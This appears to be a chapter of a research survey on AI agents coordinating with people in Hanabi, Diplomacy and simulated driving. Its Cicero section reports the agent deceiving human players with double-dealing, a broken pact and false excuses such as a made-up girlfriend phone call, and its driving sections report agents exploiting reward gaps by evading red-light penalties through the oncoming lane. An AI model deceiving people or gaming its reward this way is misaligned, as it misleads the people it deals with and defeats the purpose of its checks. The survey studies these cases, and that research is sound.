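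Experienced players disliked the other-play agent most, while novices rated the two agents about the same. Three people reached 24 points in a game with the other-play agent, yet all three gave SmartBot the strongest possible preference. Their totals over three games were 57, 68 and 70 with the other-play agent, and 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot. One participant complained about the other-play agent, "I gave him information and he just throws it away". Participants did not find it more mentally demanding than SmartBot, but their comments suggest this was often because they had given up trying to work with it.

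### Learning from a large record of human games

Neither agent in that study had trained on human games. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) used about 240,000 human games from the website BoardGameArena. An agent trained as a best response to a cloned human model, like Carroll and colleagues' agent in Overcooked, may learn tricks that work only with that model, which is also weaker than many players. The researchers' best response scored 23.19 with a cloned model that scored only 19.72 when paired with itself. They took this as a sign of the problem.

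Their method, piKL3, stays close to human play in three steps:

1. Improve the cloned model with search, using KL penalties of different strengths. This produces human-like partners of different skill levels.
2. Train an agent to play well with these partners. It chooses the move with the highest value of Q + λ log p, where Q is the expected score and p is the probability that the cloned model gives the move.
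3. Search again during real games, with a strong penalty for leaving the trained policy, to catch serious mistakes in unfamiliar positions.

In the second step, λ is 0.1. If the cloned model gives one move a probability of 50% and another 0.1%, the agent will choose the rare move only if it is worth at least 0.1 × log 500, or about 0.6 points, more than the common one. The agent therefore favors the move humans make more often when two moves are about equally good, but it can still make an unusual move that is clearly better.

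The researchers recruited 56 people of mixed ability to play with a human expert who had over 500 hours of experience and with two AI agents, piKL3 and an ordinary best response to the cloned model. The players could not communicate beforehand and did not know who their partner was. Games that ended with three mistakes scored zero.

| Participants | With a human expert | With the ordinary best response | With piKL3 |
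|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 14.5 | 16.7 | 17.2 |
| 17 beginners | 9.1 | 14.8 | 14.5 |
| 23 intermediate players | 14.6 | 19.5 | 18.5 |
| 14 experts | 23.1 | 16.9 | 19.3 |

Both agents averaged higher scores than the human experts, but the standard errors are large enough that even piKL3's lead could be chance. The experts scored much higher than either agent when paired with other experts, who knew the same conventions, but much lower when paired with beginners, who didn't. Being good at Hanabi evidently doesn't make someone a good partner for a stranger, even when both are human.

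Hu and colleagues then had experts play repeatedly with both agents, for over 220 games in total. The experts averaged 22.2 points with piKL3 and 21.2 with the ordinary best response, and 32% of their games with piKL3 were perfect, compared with 23% with the best response. Neither difference was statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.097 and p = 0.058).

### Learning from a small one

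Most tasks don't have 240,000 recorded examples, so the public test introduced in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) gives entrants only 1,858 recorded two-player games and 1,221 three-player games. Entrants' agents play 1,000 games with proxy humans, which the organizers keep on their own server so that nobody can train against them.

The proxies learned from more than 147,000 games on another site, hanab.live, whose players share a written collection of strategies called the H-Group conventions. Proxies trained only by cloning were fragile, and the three-player versions scored zero in 66% to 76% of games with their own copies. The organizers trained them further by self-play, with a KL penalty to keep them close to the cloned policy. This reduced the share of zero scores to below 0.4%, and the proxies still predicted human moves nearly as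 well as before.

The organizers published these average scores with the challenge:

| Agent | Human games in training | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | None | 21.04 | Not tested |
| Best response to a cloned model | Small set | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | None | 14.01 | 11.55 |
| Other-play | None | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| Cloning, then self-play with a KL penalty | Small set | 12.76 | 14.03 |
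| Self-play | None | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1, given the conventions | No Hanabi training | 9.91 | 14.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No Hanabi training | 5.43 | 14.38 |
| Cloning alone | Small set | 2.12 | 3.31 |
| Best response to a cloned model | Full set | 22.59 | 18.80 |

With two players, off-belief learning beat every method that used the small set of human games, but a best response trained with the full set did better still. Dizdarević and colleagues conclude that current methods can't make good use of a small sample. They didn't test an off-belief agent adjusted to the small set, which seems an obvious thing to try. Fictitious Co-Play, which worked well with people in Overcooked, did poorly in Hanabi even with 144 training partners.

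DeepSeek-R1, a language model released in January 2025, played from written descriptions of the game. A description of the conventions nearly doubled its two-player score, but it still scored zero in at least half of those games. With three players, it had the highest score of any agent that kept to the data limit, though it played only 100 games and its lead was small. Current language models are much stronger, so these results are a poor guide to how well they would play. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) tested 17 language models on Hanabi and found that training a small open model on rated moves and recorded games raised its score to match those of strong proprietary reasoning models. A model that plays well with other language models may still not understand the conventions of a particular group of people, which the challenge tests with its proxies.

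The proxies represent only one community of skilled players, and Dizdarević and colleagues had not yet tested them in games with people.

### Score or preference

Tests with proxy humans can measure an agent's score but not whether people would want to play with it again. In *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) studied how scores relate to people's preferences, with 241 people and eight agents. Participants rated each agent's teamwork from 0 to 35. The correlation between this rating and the team's score was 0.35, but it fell to 0.20 when an agent that moved at random was excluded. With that agent excluded, an agent's average score with unrelated AI partners had almost no correlation with its teamwork rating.

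Visible mistakes seem to matter more than their effect on the score suggests. Participants could click a button when a move looked questionable. In 43% of the clicks that followed the agent playing a card, the agent already had enough information to know the card was unplayable.

Off-belief agents got some of the highest ratings, so people don't object to learned partners as such. SmartBot and the other-play agent got similar ratings, unlike in 2021. The difference may be because the earlier participants were mostly experienced players, the group that disliked the other-play agent.

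An agent's score with people is a better test of coordination than their ratings of it, because the score measures what both players are trying to achieve, while a rating can depend on a few memorable blunders. But, as in Overcooked, the score also includes gains from the person adjusting to the agent. In the 2021 study, scores were significantly higher in the second set of games than in the first, probably because people were learning to adapt. So when two agents score about the same, the one people prefer is the better partner, especially if people are free to stop using it.

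## Diplomacy: alliances with people, with and without human games

Hanabi players win or lose together, so they have no reason to mislead each other. In Diplomacy, a board game about Europe before the First World War, each of seven players needs allies, but only one can win outright. An agent therefore has to learn the conventions people use to cooperate and judge when its allies are likely to betray it. Researchers at Meta built several Diplomacy agents in 2021 and 2022. One learned without any human games, others stayed close to human play, and one negotiated in English.

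### The rules

The map has 75 regions, of which 34 are supply centers. Each player starts with three or four centers and the same number of units (armies and fleets), and a player who gains 18 centers wins. On each turn, all players secretly write orders for their units and then reveal them at the same time. A unit can stay where it is, move to a neighboring region, support another unit, or help carry an army across water.

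All units are equally strong, so a unit can't push another out of a region without support from a third, which may belong to a different player. The support order must match the move exactly. If a German army supports a French army's move from Burgundy to Belgium, but France sends its army in Picardy instead, the German order has no effect.

If nobody reaches 18 centers, the players share the result. Under the scoring system in most of the experiments below, a player with C centers scores C² divided by the sum of all players' squared center counts. If four players finish with 12, 10, 8 and 4 centers, they score about 44%, 31%, 20% and 5%. Seven equally good players would each average 14.3%.

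In the full game, players negotiate privately in pairs before each turn, and their promises aren't binding. "No-press" Diplomacy bans messages, so players signal through their orders, for example by supporting a neighbor's unit that is in no danger. *DipLLM* (2025), which fine-tunes a language model to play Diplomacy, describes these signals as a layer of negotiation through actions.

### DORA: learning without human games

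A player's action is a full set of orders for all their units, and there are often more than 10²⁰ legal ones on a single turn. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, introduced an agent called DORA that learned to handle this through self-play alone. One of its networks proposes actions and another estimates each player's final score from a position. On each turn of a training game, DORA takes four steps:

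1. It samples actions from the first network and keeps up to 50 of the most probable for each player.
2. It uses the second network to estimate where combinations of these actions would lead, and calculates an approximate equilibrium among them.
3. It looks for an action outside the list that would do better against this equilibrium. If it finds one, it adds it and recalculates.
4. It usually plays an action drawn from the equilibrium, and both networks learn from the calculation.

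Leaving aside the reward at the end of the game, the estimated value V of a position s changes by

V(s) ← (1 − α)V(s) + α Σ σ(a) V(position after a),

where a is a combination of all players' actions, σ(a) is its probability in the equilibrium, and α sets the size of the step.

The third step matters because good actions can be very rare. In one game, a human player had more than 4 million possible actions, and just two of them would trap and destroy the agent's army. People spotted them quickly, but the agent had considered neither. DORA therefore takes an action that already looks good and changes the orders of the units around one place on the map, rather than searching at random.

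The researchers first tested DORA on a two-player version, France against Austria, where the minimax guarantee applies in principle. Five leading players, including the top-ranked one, played 26 games against it after practicing as much as they wanted. DORA averaged 87%, or 78% after a correction for luck in its own random choices. It won all 13 games as Austria. As France, which is much harder to play, it averaged 66% after the correction.

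New agents trained only to beat DORA won up to 90.5% of their games against it. Like the Go program KataGo, DORA could beat the best people while remaining far from an equilibrium. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that exploiting a fixed opponent is much easier than being hard to exploit, because the attacker doesn't have to keep its own play unpredictable.

### Seven players and incompatible ways to play

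The researchers then trained DORA from scratch on the seven-player no-press game. To compare two agents, they put one copy of the first agent in games with six copies of the second. One comparison was with SearchBot, an earlier agent that imitates human games and improves its moves by searching for an equilibrium on each turn.

| One agent | Six opponents | The one agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
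| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |

The lone agent scored below 14.3%, the score expected of an equally good player, in all four cases. A difference in skill can't explain this by itself, because the better agent should then score above 14.3% when it is the lone agent.

The likely explanation is that each group has its own conventions. If two players want to attack a third, they have to agree on which one moves and which one supports. Either arrangement works, but the attack fails if both move or both support. Six copies of DORA share conventions for such choices that a newcomer lacks.

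Bakhtin and colleagues call this the first strong evidence that Diplomacy has multiple equilibria. It isn't proof, because they didn't show that either run had reached an equilibrium, and DORA's weaknesses in the two-player game suggest that DORA may not have. Some of the lone agent's losses could also come from positions it had never practiced. But the results show that separate self-play runs can learn incompatible ways to play Diplomacy, as they do in Hanabi.

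### Why starting from human play was not enough

Bakhtin and colleagues also tried to remedy this by starting self-play with networks that already imitated people. Their best agent of this kind always used a network trained on human games to propose actions during training. After 50,000 updates, it scored 36.3% playing alone against six SearchBots, far better than DORA, but its score fell to 34.3% after 100,000 updates and 28.4% after 300,000. When self-play could also change the network that proposed actions, the score was only 20.5% after 100,000 updates and 18.6% after 300,000.

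More practice therefore made these agents worse at playing with human-like opponents. Human data gave them a good starting point, but the reward did not keep their play close to it. All seven players in a training game are copies of the same agent, so if they gradually change how they signal or whom they support, they all change together and still understand each other.

Jacob and colleagues found that the best of these agents predicted only 37.8% of people's orders, and DORA predicted 29.1%. In a later test against a mixed group of agents, DORA scored 13%. The agent that started from human play but could change freely had by then lost most of the benefit of that start, and it scored 15%.

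### piKL: returning to human play on every turn

Jacob and colleagues' method, piKL, keeps a policy cloned from human games as a fixed anchor and uses it in the calculation on every turn. The name combines π, the usual symbol for a policy, with the KL penalty. The method works as follows:

1. Sample up to 30 likely actions for each player from a policy network.
2. Draw one of these actions for each player, using the player's current policy.
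3. For every action a that a player could have chosen, calculate what it would have earned against the others' draws. Average these results over all rounds so far to get Q(a).
4. Update each player's policy with the formula below, then go back to step 2.

π(a) ∝ exp{[Q(a) + λ log τ(a)] / (κ + λ)}

Here τ is the anchor policy and λ is the strength of the KL penalty. κ keeps the policy from concentrating on a few actions too early, and it shrinks toward zero over the rounds. Once κ is negligible, the formula becomes τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ), the solution for a single decision with known rewards.

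Suppose a player has only two possible actions. People choose one 100 times as often as the other, but the rarer one would raise the player's final score by 5 percentage points. piKL plays the rarer action 1.6% of the time at λ = 0.1, 60% of the time at λ = 0.01, and practically always at λ = 0.0001.

At λ = 0.1, piKL predicted people's orders about as well as the cloned policy did, and scored 1.4 times as much in games with six copies of that policy. At λ = 0.001, it predicted people's orders better than a search without the penalty did, and scored about 5% higher. A small penalty for departing from human play therefore made the agent stronger in these games, probably because it predicted the other players' orders more accurately.

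### DiL-piKL: a human-like model of others and a freer policy for oneself

Some people follow common practice closely while others calculate more. DiL-piKL ("distributional lambda piKL") allows for this by replacing the single λ with a range of values. In each round of the calculation, every player draws a λ at random and uses it to update their policy. The usual values are 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, all equally likely.

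Bakhtin and colleagues used this method in an agent called Diplodocus. When it predicts the other players' actions, it includes strongly human-like versions of them. When it chooses its own action, it uses only the lowest value, 0.0001, so it can depart from human habits if that helps it. The other players don't know this, so Diplodocus models them as expecting an ordinary player. If people in a neighbor's position usually offer a certain support, Diplodocus can count on it while giving orders that few people would think of. On the first turn it uses higher values, which makes its openings more varied and more human.

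The researchers also built BRBot, a best response to a cloned human policy. As in Hanabi, the risk is that such an agent relies on the clone's mistakes. DiL-piKL models players as less likely to make an error when it would badly hurt their results.

Diplodocus also learned through self-play, using DORA's training method with DiL-piKL in place of DORA's equilibrium calculation. The human anchor stayed fixed throughout training, so the agent couldn't gradually drift away from it. Diplodocus-High, trained with λ values of 0.01 and 0.1, became much stronger while its predictions of human moves stayed accurate. The other version, Diplodocus-Low, trained with λ values of 0.0001 and 0.1.

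### The Diplodocus tournament

The researchers then held a 200-game no-press tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one of four agents. The players knew that one of the seven was an AI but not which one. The Elo ratings adjust for opponents' strength and the country each player had.

| Player | Elo rank | Average score | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% ± 4% | 50 |
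| Best-ranked person | 2 | 25% ± 6% | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% ± 4% | 50 |
| BRBot | 6 | 23% ± 4% | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | 13% ± 3% | 50 |

The ranks cover the 43 participants who played at least five games. Bakhtin and colleagues warn that the error margins are too large to conclude that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or even clearly better than BRBot. The evidence that Diplodocus outplays DORA is much stronger, with a gap of 14 percentage points and a standard error of about 5. DORA did about as well as an average participant, although the same method had produced a program that beat the best players at the two-player game.

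Three experts also reviewed games by all four agents without knowing which was which. One thought DORA misjudged what people were likely to do. As Turkey, it kept expecting Russia not to attack, and it didn't seem to allow for players who wanted revenge. The same expert said that BRBot signaled friendship to everyone, so the other players couldn't tell whom it would really work with.

All three experts said they would most like to cooperate with one of the two Diplodocus agents, but they disagreed about which. One preferred Diplodocus-Low and least wanted to work with Diplodocus-High. Another preferred Diplodocus-High and called Diplodocus-Low very weak. Each expert saw only seven games per agent, and no two experts saw the same game, so they may have been reacting to differences between the games as much as between the agents.

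Diplodocus played unconventionally even though its calculations kept it close to human play. In *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop a later Meta agent, recalls that Diplodocus played Germany mainly with fleets, although people traditionally rely on armies. This left Germany open to a French attack, but most French players didn't see a fleet-based Germany as a threat and left it alone. In another game, Diplodocus abandoned all of England and later reconquered it.

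Zijlstra now fights harder for easily defended areas and worries less about his home centers. He still avoids Diplodocus's full German opening because it risks everything on one alliance, even though he suspects it would improve his average score. People may sensibly prefer steadier results, but Diplodocus's training counted only the average score.

### Cicero: connecting plans to messages

Also in 2022, Meta introduced Cicero, an agent for the full game that negotiates in English. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, describes how Cicero combines a language model with a planner based on piKL. The two are connected by an "intent", a set of planned orders for Cicero and the player it is writing to.

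The language model learned from 40,408 online games containing nearly 13 million messages. The messages didn't record what the players were planning, so the researchers trained another model to infer it from the conversation. Players sometimes lie, so this second model learned only from turns where the players appeared truthful about their orders. It then labeled every message with an intent, and the language model learned what a person with that intent would write.

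In a game, Cicero works through these steps again whenever it sends or receives a message:

1. A cloned policy predicts each player's orders from the board and from that player's conversation with Cicero.
2. The planner uses this prediction as the anchor and adjusts it with piKL, so it takes a promise less seriously if the player would gain by breaking it.
3. Cicero chooses the orders that do best against these predictions, with a weak pull toward what a person would do after the same conversations.
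4. For the recipient of its next message, it picks the orders that would help Cicero most, from among those the recipient is fairly likely to give.
5. The language model writes possible messages based on both sets of orders. Filters remove nonsense, messages that conflict with the plan, and messages that would hurt Cicero's prospects.

In one example, Cicero plays France and offers to end a damaging fight with England. If England agrees, Cicero predicts an 85% chance that the English fleet will withdraw, and Cicero pulls back too. If England replies that it can't trust France, Cicero predicts about a 90% chance of an attack and keeps its defenses in place. If England agrees only if France abandons two important positions, Cicero withdraws its fleet but leaves its armies where they are.

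Self-play trained the network Cicero uses to evaluate positions, with a KL penalty to keep play close to human games. The self-play games included no conversations, because simulating them would have taken too much computation. Cicero's English therefore comes entirely from human text, and self-play contributes only to its judgment of the board.

Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league between August and October 2022. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. Among the 19 who played at least five games, it came second. Nobody told the players in advance that they were facing an AI. One mentioned a suspicion after a game, but no message during the games suggested that anyone had noticed. The league allowed only five minutes of negotiation per turn, which may have helped hide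 Cicero's mistakes.

### Winning by tactics or by talking

These results don't show how much the conversation contributed. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) tested this in two ways and concluded that Cicero wins mainly through tactics.

They first ran 180 games, each among seven copies of Cicero, only three of which could send messages. In some games the three used ordinary English, in others they could exchange only messages about moves, and in others the program replaced their messages with random ones from old games. The best type of message brought only 0.2 more supply centers than random messages, a difference that could be chance. By comparison, playing France brought 2.8 more than playing Russia. But copies of Cicero can predict each other fairly well without talking, so messages may matter more with people, who might distrust a player who keeps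 silent or writes nonsense.

The researchers then held 24 games in which two to four people played and copies of Cicero took the other seats. A Cicero won 20 of them. Cicero had 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if every seat had an equal chance. It also averaged more centers than people did with every country, though the gap was large for Austria (7.9 centers to 1.0) and tiny for Italy (4.1 to 3.9).

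To measure persuasion, the researchers asked people to enter their planned orders before the negotiations. They counted a suggestion as successful if the recipient hadn't planned the move but then made it. People succeeded with 21.1% of their suggestions to other people, while Cicero succeeded with 10.9%, about half the rate. Both made suggestions in about 8% of their messages.

Players in this study knew they were playing against bots, and by the end of a game they could usually tell which opponents were Cicero. People may be less willing to do a favor for a program, which may explain part of the difference in persuasion. Players also reported lying in 5.3% of their messages to Cicero (273 of roughly 5,150), compared with 2.0% of their messages to other people (45 of 2,276). Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that people expected Cicero not to hold a grudge.

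The evidence suggests that Cicero was a better tactician than negotiator. But the two skills are hard to separate, because its planner used its conversations with people to predict their moves, which can help an agent even if it rarely changes their minds.

### Whether Cicero was honest

Cicero's developers wrote that they had made it "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", and one of them said publicly that Cicero would "never intentionally backstab". In *AI Deception* (2023), Park, Goldstein and colleagues dispute both claims. They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some goal other than the truth, so an AI can deceive without having beliefs or intentions.

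Park and colleagues found several examples of deception in Cicero's games. Playing France, it agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea, then told England that it would help defend the North Sea, and then told Germany that England believed this. They argue that Cicero hadn't just changed its mind, because it had made the plan with Germany first. In another game, it broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia. After a ten-minute technical failure, it explained its absence by saying it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

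Cicero was designed to be honest, and Zijlstra says in Dharna and colleagues that it generally didn't lie about its plans, because players who catch a lie stop trusting the liar. But when Cicero was about to attack another player, every honest message would have revealed the attack. The filter that blocks messages harmful to Cicero's prospects rejected them all, so Cicero went silent. On the next turn, it would often apologize for not having seen the other player's message in time. Players often accepted this excuse and kept working with Cicero.

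The excuse was false, but Cicero's safeguards weren't designed to catch it. An intent contains only military orders, so the system could check whether a message fitted the planned moves, but not whether Cicero had missed a message or had a girlfriend. The language model had learned such excuses from people, who often make them after a silence. Promises about later turns also had a weaker basis, because the planner chose only the current turn's orders and a model that imitates people supplied the rest. Cicero could also make a promise that matched its plan, then change the plan without telling anyone.

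Wongkamjan and colleagues' figures are more favorable to the developers. Their software detected broken commitments in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people, compared with 1.5% of people's messages to each other. These rates are rough because only about half of the cases it flagged were real. The software could also detect only promises about specific moves. People suspected 14.4% of Cicero's messages of being lies, twice the rate for messages from other people. But they were very bad at spotting lies. Of the 162 messages from other people that they flagged, the senders had marked only five as lies.

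Cicero probably broke fewer specific promises than its human opponents. That is compatible with the developers' word "largely", and since the game allows lying, Cicero was not an unusually dishonest player. But the North Sea example is hard to reconcile with "never intentionally backstab", and Cicero's silences and excuses misled people even when its statements about its next move were accurate. The developers also acknowledged that some of its messages contradicted its plans, and that it didn't consider how a message would affect a relationship over the rest of the game.

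### Language models without a Diplomacy planner

Newer language models can play the full game without a purpose-built planner or training on human Diplomacy games. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) provides software that lets any large language model play this way. The software describes the board in words and prompts the model to keep a private diary and rate each rival on a five-step scale from enemy to ally. After each round of negotiation, it prompts the model to record the moves it has agreed to and whether it intends to make them. Researchers can then compare the model's promises, its private plans and its moves. Cicero's critics had to infer most of this from its messages and moves. A model's private notes may not reflect how it chose its move, so they are useful but not conclusive evidence of an intention to deceive.

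In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label messages from human games with eight tactics, such as discussing moves, building rapport, apologizing and paying compliments. Players who used any of these tactics more tended to gain more supply centers that year. The correlation was strongest for discussing specific moves (0.24), followed by building rapport (0.20). Eventual winners also used more of these tactics than losers with the same number of centers.

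These links are modest and don't prove that the tactics caused the gains. A player whose plans are going well may simply have more to discuss and more people who want to discuss it. Li and colleagues also found that language models use a different mix of tactics from people, and that fine-tuning on human games brings their mix closer to the human one. This makes the models sound more like human players, but not necessarily more persuasive or better at keeping promises.

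## Driving: sharing the road with human drivers

Each driver has their own destination and would rather not wait, but nobody wants a crash. Driving is therefore a mixed-motive game, though with much less conflict than Diplomacy. It also depends on conventions. Some are laws, such as which side to drive on and who goes first at a junction, and others are habits, such as how much space to leave when passing. Agents that share unusual habits may drive safely among copies of themselves but endanger people.

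### Steering self-play with 20 observations

Lerer and Peysakhovich needed only 20 recorded actions, two for each of the ten drivers in their road game, to steer self-play to the side of the road that the group already used. Their method, observationally augmented self-play, trains each agent to maximize

reward in self-play + λ Σ log π(a | s),

where the sum covers a small record of situations s and the actions a that drivers in the existing group took in them. The second term is larger when the agent would probably have done the same. The agents practiced for 800,000 games, so almost all of their skill came from self-play.

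The recorded actions only need to give the policy an early bias toward the group's convention, which self-play then strengthens. They don't have to teach it to drive. Lerer and Peysakhovich proved a version of this for a simple two-player learning rule, in games where following a convention earns a higher reward the more closely the partner follows it. In these games, using the recorded actions never makes the group's convention harder to reach, and with the right observations, learning reaches it from more starting points.

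The method can find a convention that self-play misses. In a hunting game, two agents can each gather plants worth 1 point or catch a stag together for 5 points each. Agents trained by ordinary self-play never learned to hunt, because an agent that goes after the stag early in training is usually alone. Agents that also had a moderate number of observations of successful hunters often learned to join them.

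All of this assumes the existing group already plays an equilibrium. Human drivers do so only roughly, because they speed, hesitate and misjudge gaps.

### GIGAFLOW: 1.6 billion kilometers without human driving data

Researchers at Apple trained a driving agent without human driving data. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner et al., 2025) describes GIGAFLOW, a simulator in which up to 150 copies of one agent share a map as cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians. A full training run covers 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in less than ten days on one machine with eight GPUs.

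The researchers then tested a single trained policy on three public benchmarks, without further training on any of them. Each earlier program in the table was designed or trained for one benchmark.

| Benchmark | Other cars | GIGAFLOW policy | Best earlier program |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | Follow rules, with staged hazards | 94.7 | 88.3 |
| nuPlan | Follow rules, from recorded starting positions | 93.8 | 92.2 |
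| Waymax | Follow recorded human paths, at speeds set by a rule | 99.2 | 94.3 |

In the tests on recorded scenes, a rule controlled the other cars' speed on both nuPlan and Waymax, so those cars did not respond as people would. It is therefore generous of Cusumano-Towner and colleagues to describe these tests as driving among human drivers.

In a separate test, copies of the agent, all set to drive cautiously, averaged more than 3 million km between incidents. American drivers average about 829,000 km per crash reported to the police. But the agents shared the road only with their own copies and didn't have to interpret camera images, so the comparison is weak evidence of how safe they would be on a real street.

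### How people's expectations entered the reward

GIGAFLOW's reward has nine terms. Agents gain reward for reaching their destinations and making progress, and lose it for colliding, leaving the road, accelerating harshly, reversing or crossing a stop line at a red light. Another term rewards keeping to the lane and facing the right way along it, and the last is a small penalty for time spent moving.

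Several of these terms describe what people expect of a driver. The map marks each lane's direction and the reward favors following it, so the agents didn't have to develop their own convention for which side of the road to use. Training included mirror images of the maps, which probably helped on nuPlan, where some scenes come from Singapore, where people drive on the left. Like OpenAI's Dota 2 program, the system learned from no human examples but still relied on human knowledge in its reward.

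Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call the reward minimalistic, while Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, call its terms "individually tuned". Eugene Vinitsky worked on both this paper and GIGAFLOW. Both descriptions are partly right. People had to choose the terms and their ranges, but each simulated driver received mostly random weights within those ranges. Some drivers were cautious, some tended to run red lights, and a few drove against the traffic. Since agents couldn't see each other's weights, they had to cope with all of these styles, much as agents in Overcooked learned from varied partners.

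The designers also had up to 5% of drivers occasionally fail to see other vehicles and up to 10% brake suddenly for no reason. They limited red lights to ten seconds because an agent that gives more weight to early rewards might otherwise learn to run the lights.

The resulting traffic looked fairly human. On a benchmark that measures how closely simulated traffic matches recordings, GIGAFLOW scored 0.62, the best imitation model in the comparison scored 0.66, and the recorded drivers scored 0.72. These differences are larger than they look, because a policy that left every vehicle parked scored 0.50.

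### When the reward leaves out a rule

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) independently tried the same approach in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*. They trained agents on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, where they eventually hope to use the agents in a real car. Their reward left out a driving convention by not penalizing agents for crossing the line where a side road meets a main road.

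In 63 staged encounters, a car on a main road met a car on a side road, both controlled by the same policy. The cars never collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of the encounters. Hiding the stop lines changed who yielded in only one encounter. The copies had found a reliable way to decide who goes first, but it did not follow the legal right of way. A human driver on the main road would expect the side-road car to wait.

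Some agents also exploited a gap in the red-light rule. The penalty applied only to crossing a line in the agent's own lane, so they drove around it through the oncoming lane. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers reviewed. Most of the others came from a difference between the training rules and the benchmark's rules. At crosswalks, the agents stopped for a waiting pedestrian only 39% of the time.

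These agents were much weaker than GIGAFLOW's. Their networks were about a tenth of the size and had far less training, and the better-studied agent scored 29 on a CARLA test where GIGAFLOW scored 93. GIGAFLOW may therefore not share these faults. Writing the missing rules is hard. Sisask and colleagues could not find a general way to calculate whether a car had yielded, and they suggest learning such behavior from human data.

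### Thirty minutes of human driving

Human data can also correct habits that nobody thought to penalize in the reward. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, note that copies of the same agent may drive too close together for people, because each copy can rely on the others to react as it would. They trained agents by self-play with a penalty for departing from a policy cloned from 30 minutes of human driving. In unfamiliar scenes with recorded traffic, the collision rate fell from 27.3% to 14.65%, which is still far too high for practical use. Their simulator was slow, so the agents had only 140 million steps of practice.

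*SPACeR* (2025) used a much larger imitation model as the anchor, trained on 500,000 recorded scenes, and a billion steps of self-play. Cornelisse and colleagues instead kept the human data small and increased the practice to 20 billion steps, about 63 years of driving. Their method has two stages:

1. Clone an anchor policy from 200 recordings, each nine seconds long, of an expert driving one of Waymo's cars by hand. This is the 30 minutes of human data.
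2. Freeze the anchor, as with Diplodocus, and train a new agent from scratch by self-play, with a KL penalty for departing from the anchor.

The agent gets 1 point for reaching its destination and loses 1 for colliding or leaving the road. The reward has no terms for lanes, comfort or politeness. Training takes 15 hours on a single consumer graphics card.

The anchor itself drives poorly. Among recorded traffic, it reached its destination without a collision or leaving the road in only 37% of scenes, while the agent trained with it did so in 97%, so most of the skill came from self-play. The penalty also works fairly well even with a poor anchor, because it weights each action by how often the anchor takes it. The agent is penalized most for ruling out things people often do, and can still try things they rarely do.

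Cornelisse and colleagues tested the agents in 10,000 new scenes. The agent controlled one car, and the other road users repeated their recorded movements. A collision counted as the agent's fault if the agent was moving toward a road user in front of it. The imitation model in the table, SMART, learned only from human driving.

| Training | Human driving used | All collisions | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
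|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | None | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with anchor | 10 minutes | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with anchor | 3 hours | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 hours | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| Imitation | 30 minutes | 17.9% | 12.5% | 16.8% |
| Imitation | 52 days | 4.4% | 1.6% | 1.1% |

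Training with 30 minutes of human driving data cut the agents' at-fault collisions by two thirds, to less than half the rate of the imitation model, which had learned from 52 days of data. When the imitation model controlled every vehicle, 6.1% of them collided, compared with 0.2% for the agents trained with the 30-minute anchor. Those agents had spent years of simulated time driving among others that responded to them, while the imitation model had learned from a fixed set of recordings.

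The collisions also became less severe. Cornelisse and colleagues measured how much each crash changed the agent's velocity, which is a good predictor of injury. The change exceeded 15 mph in 23.3% of at-fault collisions after self-play alone, and in 2.0% for the anchored agent they analyzed. That agent had only 62 at-fault collisions, so 2.0% is about one crash, and the true share could easily be several times higher. Still, chance is unlikely to explain the drop from dozens of severe crashes to about one.

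### Why the agents slowed down

Much of the change seems to come from speed. Agents trained by self-play alone finished a scene in 3.8 seconds (38 steps) on average, while anchored agents took 6.4 seconds (64 steps). The person in the recording might have taken the full nine seconds to reach the same point.

The self-trained agents hurry because reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards. Here each step of delay reduces the value of the reward by 1%, so reaching the destination is worth about 0.68 after 38 steps (0.99³⁸) and about 0.53 after 64. Nobody intended to reward haste, but an agent with no other reason to slow down will take small risks to arrive sooner. In the researchers' videos, self-trained agents squeeze through narrow gaps, while anchored agents leave more space and wait for others to pass.

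Cornelisse and colleagues compared their agents with self-play on a very simple reward, not with GIGAFLOW, whose reward penalizes harsh driving. So their results show that half an hour of human driving data can replace a good deal of reward design, but not that it works better.

### How much human data is enough

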